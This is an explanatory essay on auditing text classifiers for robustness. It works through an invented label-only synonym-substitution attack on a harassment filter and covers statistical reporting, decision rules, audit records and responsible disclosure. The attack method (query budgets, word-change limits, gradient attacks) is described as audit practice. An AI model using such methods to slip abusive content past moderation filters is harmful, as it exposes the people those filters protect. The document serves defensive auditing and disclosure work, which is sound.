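Developers also have an interest in this debate. Casper and colleagues cite a 2021 submission in which Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. This is partly fair, because a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, and its source code reveals little about them. But that is not a reason to deny auditors the weights, logs or test results.

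More recent work casts doubt on whether any one kind of access is enough. The false answers described in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* can defeat purely external tests. Even an auditor who has the code and training data may not detect the selective choice of models described in *Adversarial Multiplicity*.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. The 2024 paper that treats black-box access as a minimum also examines when auditors need stronger access, and Casper and colleagues accept that black-box tests can show that a failure exists. The papers disagree mainly about what auditors may claim from black-box tests alone.

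### What each kind of access adds

| Access | What it adds to a robustness test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Wrong decisions by the service as users meet it | Errors that the search missed, and the cause of those it found |
| Scores | Guidance before the label flips, and a way to recognise borderline cases | Whether the altered text kept its correct label |
| Weights | Gradient-based attacks, some formal proofs, and a fixed copy to test without limits on calls | The effect of filters, thresholds and human reviewers |
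| Operator's logs | Which version, filter or person made a decision, and whether the service flagged the tester | Whether the operator's records are complete |
| Documentation | The meaning of the labels, the chosen thresholds and the results of earlier tests | Whether the running service matches its description |

Scores and weights mainly help an auditor find errors, while logs and documentation mainly help interpret them. An auditor who already has 60 confirmed adversarial examples will often learn more from the logs than from the weights. If the logs show that a banned-word list handled 50 of those examples without passing them to the model, an attack on the model would have tested the wrong component.

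Scores and weights are more useful after an attack fails. The auditor can use scores to check whether many altered texts nearly crossed the threshold, and can use the weights to compute gradients, which can help find replacements that the first search didn't try. If the documentation shows that the developer's earlier tests covered only English synonyms, the auditor can use the remaining queries to test other languages or rewritten sentences.

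## From a test record to an audit finding

An audit finding is a conclusion, supported by recorded evidence, about a stated requirement or claim. Even a long log of label flips is only evidence. Suppose an auditor wants to conclude from a log that small changes in wording get abusive comments past a harassment filter, and to state how often. That conclusion depends on seven premises.

| | Premise | Record that supports it | Conclusion that remains if it fails |
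|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tested system is the one in the audit's scope | Service address, account settings, version names, labels of fixed control texts | Some version or part of the service made these errors |
| 2 | The original texts represent the relevant ones | Source of the texts, selection rule, list of every text drawn | The errors exist, but their rate applies only to the texts tested |
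| 3 | The labels of the originals were correct | Raters' labels from before the attack | The service treated two equivalent texts differently, so one label is wrong |
| 4 | The alterations fall within the claim being tested | Written limits on changes, with each original beside its altered version | The classifier made errors that the claim does not cover |
| 5 | People confirm the correct labels of the altered texts | Each rater's answers, the labelling rules, accuracy on unaltered texts | The predicted labels changed, rightly or wrongly |
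| 6 | The flips recur | Repeated submissions of both versions, with times | The service made these errors at least once, perhaps by chance |
| 7 | The search followed a plan fixed in advance | Dated plan, later changes, every run including abandoned ones | The individual errors stand, but the rate may depend on choices made after seeing results |

The auditor can prove the date of the plan by sending a copy to the operator or a third party before the first submission. If the plan would help the operator prepare for the test, a third party is the better choice.

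The source of the texts can make some errors impossible to find. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from the US regulator of financial auditors, gives the example of entries missing from an account, which an auditor cannot find by sampling the entries that are there. Similarly, an auditor who samples only comments that the filter removed cannot find any that it missed.

Sampling from all comments avoids this but can require a lot of reading. If 2% of comments are harassment, raters have to read about 30,000 to find 600. Sampling from user-reported comments requires less reading, but the finding then covers only reported harassment.

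### An invented audit of a harassment filter

In this invented example, a filter labels comments "harassment" or "allowed". The auditor draws 600 English comments at random from those that users reported in June 2026 and raters confirmed as harassment. Under the plan, a label-only synonym attack can make up to 200 queries per comment and change at most 10% of the words. Three raters then judge each altered comment whose label flips to "allowed", and the flip counts only if at least two of them still call the comment harassment.

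For the confirmation runs, the auditor submits each original and each altered comment ten more times, alternating between them. An error counts as repeatable if the original gets "harassment" in at least nine of those ten runs and the altered version gets "allowed" in at least nine of its ten.

| Stage | Comments | Share of the 540 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 600 | – |
| Correctly labelled before any change | 540 | 100% |
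| Label flipped within 200 queries | 216 | 40.0% |
| Judged valid by the raters | 150 | 27.8% |
| Error repeatable | 141 | 26.1% |

The confirmed rate is 141/540, or 26.1%. A different random sample would have given a slightly different rate, and a confidence interval estimates how much it might vary. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for proportions because it also works well when the rate is close to 0% or 100%:

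[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of texts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.261 and n = 540, the centre is 0.263 and the margin is 0.037, which gives an interval of 22.6% to 30.0%.

The auditor should also report the 60 comments that the filter missed before anyone altered them. Adding the 141 confirmed errors gives 201 of 600 reported comments (33.5%) that got past the filter either as written or after a few synonym changes.

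### What the interval leaves out

The interval covers only sampling error. If the attack had missed half of the vulnerable comments, the interval would be just as wide, but the true share would be about 52%, far outside it. Testing 5,400 comments and getting the same rate would narrow the interval to about 25.0% to 27.3%, but the attack would still miss the same kinds of error.

Financial auditors make the same distinction. The PCAOB separates sampling risk, which shrinks as the sample grows, from nonsampling risk, which remains even if the auditor examines every item. Nonsampling risk includes choosing an unsuitable procedure and failing to recognise an error in a document. In a robustness test, a weak attack is an unsuitable procedure, and a rater who misjudges a comment is like an auditor who reads a document and misses the error.

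Raters' mistakes can move the rate in either direction. If the raters wrongly confirmed 14 of the 141 comments, the correct rate is 23.5%. If they wrongly rejected 20 of the other flips, and those 20 were repeatable, the correct rate is 29.8%.

Unclear cases need a similar check. For items that an auditor cannot examine, the PCAOB suggests asking whether the conclusion would change if all of them were misstated. Suppose the raters marked 18 of the 66 unconfirmed flips "unclear" rather than rejecting them. Counting all 18 as repeatable errors raises the rate to 159/540, or 29.4%. If the operator had promised a rate of at most 10%, this would not change the conclusion. If the promised maximum were 28%, it could, and the auditor would need more raters or clearer labelling rules.

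### Three ways to write the finding

The data support this finding:

> Between 7 and 11 September 2026, the auditor attacked the filter through its public interface, replacing at most 10% of a comment's words with synonyms and using at most 200 queries per comment. The sample was 540 reported English comments that the filter had correctly labelled as harassment. For 141 of them (26.1%; 95% interval 22.6% to 30.0%, sampling error only), the attack found an error that raters confirmed and that recurred on resubmission. More of these comments may be vulnerable.

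A shorter version is too strong:

> Synonym changes get 26.1% of harassment past the filter, and the other 73.9% is safe from them.

The first half presents the result of a search as an everyday error rate and omits that the sample contained only reported comments in English. The second half presents failed searches as proof of safety.

This version is too weak:

> Some changes in wording may affect the filter's results in certain cases.

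That was true before the audit and is true of almost any text classifier. The auditor has 141 confirmed errors, so "may" understates the evidence. The sentence also gives the operator nothing to repair or dispute, because it leaves out the kind of change, the number of errors and the test conditions.

### How the operator's claim changes the conclusion

The same 141 errors can refute one claim and have little bearing on another.

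**"No known failures"** is a claim about what the operator knew. The audit shows that failures exist, but the operator may not have known about them. To test the claim, the auditor needs complaints, moderators' corrections and earlier test results. A single email reporting such an error before the operator made the claim would refute it. Once the operator has the audit results, it cannot truthfully repeat the claim unless it has fixed the errors.

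**"At least 90% robust to synonym changes."** The auditor first has to establish what the percentage measures.

| Possible meaning | Result of the invented audit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of correctly labelled harassing comments have no synonym version that the filter gets wrong | Confirmed errors for 26.1% | Contradicted for reported comments |
| The filter labels at least 90% of harassing comments correctly under an attack like this one | 399 of 600 correct, or 66.5% | Contradicted for reported comments |
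| At least 90% of random synonym versions get the correct label | Not measured | Open |
| The operator's own attack succeeds on at most 10% of comments | A different test | Open until the auditor sees the operator's records |

The first conclusion holds up well against judging errors. The whole interval would stay above 10% unless the raters had wrongly confirmed at least 74 of the 141 comments, more than half. Any attacks the test missed would only count further against the claim. But the operator might have meant random substitutions, and a classifier can do well on those while a deliberate search still succeeds on most texts, as Yang and colleagues found. The auditor should ask for the definition before running the test, because an operator who has seen the result has a reason to choose a definition under which the claim holds.

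An attack cannot refute the claim that a filter was "tested for robustness", because the operator may have tested it and found the same errors. The relevant evidence is the operator's test record, including the date, method and version tested. If the test covered only spelling mistakes, the auditor can report that the claim is literally true but that the test did not cover synonyms. Customers may well take "tested" to mean "passed", so the finding should also include the test's result.

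### Existence, rate and compliance findings

| Finding | Evidence it needs | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the filter makes this kind of error | One confirmed, repeatable example from the system in scope | Evidence that the altered comment is not harassment, or that the error does not recur |
| Rate: the attack finds such errors for 26.1% of comments | A representative sample, a plan fixed in advance, counts for every stage and an interval | A biased sample, an undisclosed change of plan or many judging errors |
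| Compliance: the filter fails a stated requirement | An example or a rate, plus the requirement, a tolerance and a rule for applying it | Any of these problems, or a different reading of the requirement |

An existence finding doesn't need a random sample, because an auditor may look for an error wherever one seems likely. An existence finding is enough for a compliance finding only if the requirement allows no exceptions, for example if a contract states that no synonym change may get a death threat past the filter.

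In other cases, an auditor cannot tell from the rate alone whether the filter complies. An error rate of 26.1% may be unacceptable for threats but tolerable for mild insults that a moderator will also read. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a guide from a US training provider, divides a traditional finding into criteria, condition, effect and cause, usually followed by a recommendation. The 26.1% is the condition, the situation that exists. The criteria are what is required, desired or achievable, and the auditor has to get them from outside the test data. The auditor also cannot determine the cause from the test data, because labels alone don't reveal which part of the service failed.

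A tolerance makes sense only for a clearly defined quantity. The ISO/IEC (2012) guide on measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment applies to items, such as a grocery scale, with a single measurable property defined closely enough to have an essentially unique true value. "Robustness to synonyms" does not meet this condition, because its value changes with the attack, the budget and the synonym list. "The share of correctly labelled comments for which this attack finds a confirmed error within 200 queries" comes much closer. Even this rate varies a little between runs because the attack makes random choices, so the standard should state how many runs to average.

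The auditor also needs a decision rule. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, describes this as a rule for deciding from a measured value whether an item meets a specification, taking uncertainty into account. A specification can have just one limit, such as a maximum storage temperature of 4 °C. The table applies two possible rules to the invented audit with different maximum rates.

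| Maximum rate allowed | Rule 1: compare only the measured rate | Rule 2: the whole interval must lie on one side |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fail | Fail |
| 25% | Fail | Undecided |
| 28% | Pass | Undecided |
| 35% | Pass | Pass |

The rule affects the result at 25% and 28%, so the auditor has to choose it before seeing the data. A pass also applies only to the attack named in the standard. If the standard instead limits the share of comments that have any adversarial example, this test can show that the filter fails but not that it passes.

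People also disagree about who should set the standard. The DSA sets no maximum success rate for attacks on a moderation classifier, and DSA auditors have relied heavily on the platforms' own definitions. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, discusses EY's audit of Facebook, in which the criteria repeat the text of the law and sometimes add the company's interpretation, such as 72 hours for "timely" handling of complaints. Holznagel objects that auditors then check whether a platform complies with its own reading of the law instead of the law itself.

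An auditor can still legitimately use an operator's promise as a criterion if they identify it as one in the finding. *Conducting the Engagement*, guidance from the US government's audit office (GAO), lets auditors judge a public programme by its stated purpose and goals. By the same reasoning, an auditor could report that the invented filter does not meet the operator's published 90% figure. That finding would be about the operator's claim, and the auditor would need a separate argument to conclude that the operator had broken the law.

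### The minimum record

PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the US standard for documenting financial audits, offers a useful test of whether a record is complete. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work must be able to understand what the auditors did, when they did it, what they found and what they concluded. The standard does not apply to classifier tests, but a label-only test could meet the same requirement with the following record:

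- **Plan:** the claim under test, the query budget, the limits on changes, the rules for confirming a flip, and the date and reason for any later change
- **Service:** its address, the type of account, language and region settings, version names, and the labels of the control texts over time
- **Sample:** the source, the selection rule, and all 600 comments with their raters' labels, including the 60 that the filter missed
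- **Attack:** the program and its version, all settings, the synonym list, the similarity model, and the random seed, a number that lets the program repeat its random choices
- **Submissions:** the number, time, exact text and full response for every query, including refusals and errors
- **Judgements:** the instructions to raters, each rater's answers, and their accuracy on unaltered comments
- **Confirmation runs:** every repeat, including those for the nine flips that failed this check
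- **Calculation:** the program or spreadsheet that produces 141/540 and the interval from these records
- **People:** who ran the test, who reviewed it, and when

Storing every submission, including the unsuccessful ones, takes little space. The attack can make at most 108,000 submissions, which at 200 bytes per comment is about 22 megabytes of text.

PCAOB also requires auditors to keep information that contradicts their conclusions and to record disagreements within the team. For a robustness test, this includes keeping the results of an abandoned first run that found only a few errors, and recording the view of a rater who thought that most of the altered comments were harmless. Auditors must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing the report. After that they may not delete anything, but they can add material if they record the date, the reason and who prepared it. They cannot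 fill a gap in the record with an oral explanation alone.

Another auditor can resubmit the 141 pairs to check whether the reported errors still occur, or repeat the whole test on a new sample to check the rate. Even if nothing has changed, the rates from two samples of 540 comments can easily differ by up to five percentage points, so a second result of 23% would not contradict the first. If the operator has replaced the filter, neither check can confirm the original result, and the log is the main remaining evidence.

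The finding should also list the changes that would make it obsolete, as *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends. For the harassment filter, these could include a new model, a different decision threshold or a longer list of banned words.

### Published audits and checklists

A brief search in October 2026 found no published audit report or reporting checklist that includes adversarial tests of text classifiers. Such documents may exist, but an auditor who wants an example to follow will probably have to combine several sources.

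The first DSA audits offer little help. Holznagel read most of the reports and found only cautious, vaguely described tests. For one test, EY inspected a single notice submitted through Facebook's reporting system and checked that the sender received a confirmation. In its YouTube report, EY expressly gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording for TikTok and LinkedIn. A favourable conclusion in such a report is therefore no evidence that a moderation classifier can withstand an attack.

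Later reports may contain more. X's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) has an appendix with the auditor's test procedures, their timing and their results, where a reader could look for this kind of test. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that five of the seven very large platforms that had signed the EU's code of conduct on hate speech included results for it in their 2025 audits. Commitments like those in the code could provide criteria for testing a harassment filter.

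The checklist by Staufer and colleagues covers much of the context, including the system version, the auditor's access, the type of attacker considered, conflicts of interest and any redactions. An auditor would have to add the limits on word changes, the raters' judgements and the confirmation runs. Evaluation reports often omit even the items on the checklist. Of 20 reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025, 13 gave no information on access and resources, and 17 gave none on how the evaluators were chosen and paid or on their conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting on outside audits of AI developers as inconsistent, often with little detail about methods.

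German audit catalogues come closer to covering label-only testing. The *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* from BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, requires providers to consider AI-specific attacks in their risk management. According to ADVISORI's *Strategic AI governance in the financial sector*, a consultancy's summary, BSI's catalogue for finance also covers attackers who manipulate a model's output by testing it repeatedly, without knowing how it works. In July 2026, BSI published a draft of a broader AI audit framework and took comments until 31 August, according to usd AG's *A5* (2026).

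### Disclosing the examples

Publishing all 141 altered comments would let anyone check the finding, but it would also give harassers messages that get past the filter. Some comments may name real people, and publication would repeat the abuse. Keeping everything secret would protect those people, but readers would have to trust the auditor.

Different readers need different amounts of detail:

| Recipient | What the auditor provides |
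|---|---|
| Operator | All confirmed examples, with the times and settings needed to reproduce them |
| Regulator or second auditor | The full record, under confidentiality rules |
| Public | Method, counts, limits and a few examples that no longer work, without names |

The auditor can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full record, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Readers cannot reconstruct the comments from the hash, but a second auditor can use it to check that the record is the one behind the published finding.

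The auditor has little reason to withhold some of the 141 examples from the operator for a retest. A new search can test the repair, and withholding examples would leave known errors uncorrected for longer.

Delaying publication of the examples until the operator has had time to make repairs offers limited but useful protection. A determined attacker could still run one of the published search methods against the same filter, but most people who post abuse won't do that, and copying a working message takes no skill. The plan should set a deadline so that the operator cannot postpone publication indefinitely, and the auditor should resubmit the chosen examples shortly before publishing them.

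The same examples might work on other companies' filters. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends centres that forward reports of AI failures to every organisation likely to be affected. It also recommends standard report templates and legal protection for testers who act in good faith. Legal protection matters most to outside researchers, who have no contract that permits the test.

Reporting an error to several companies currently takes a lot of work. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that they ask for different information and use different categories. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the tester accessed it and the tester's location, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Only two forms ask whether the reporter has made the problem public or is about to, although recipients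 consider this critical for deciding what to fix first.

Longpre and colleagues built a reporting tool that produces one standard report and sends it to the developers, security agencies and databases that the reporter selects. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves. The tool keeps no copies because, they warn, a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Each recipient still holds a copy, so an auditor could send the comments that fool a filter only to that filter's operator, and give public databases a description of the weakness without them.
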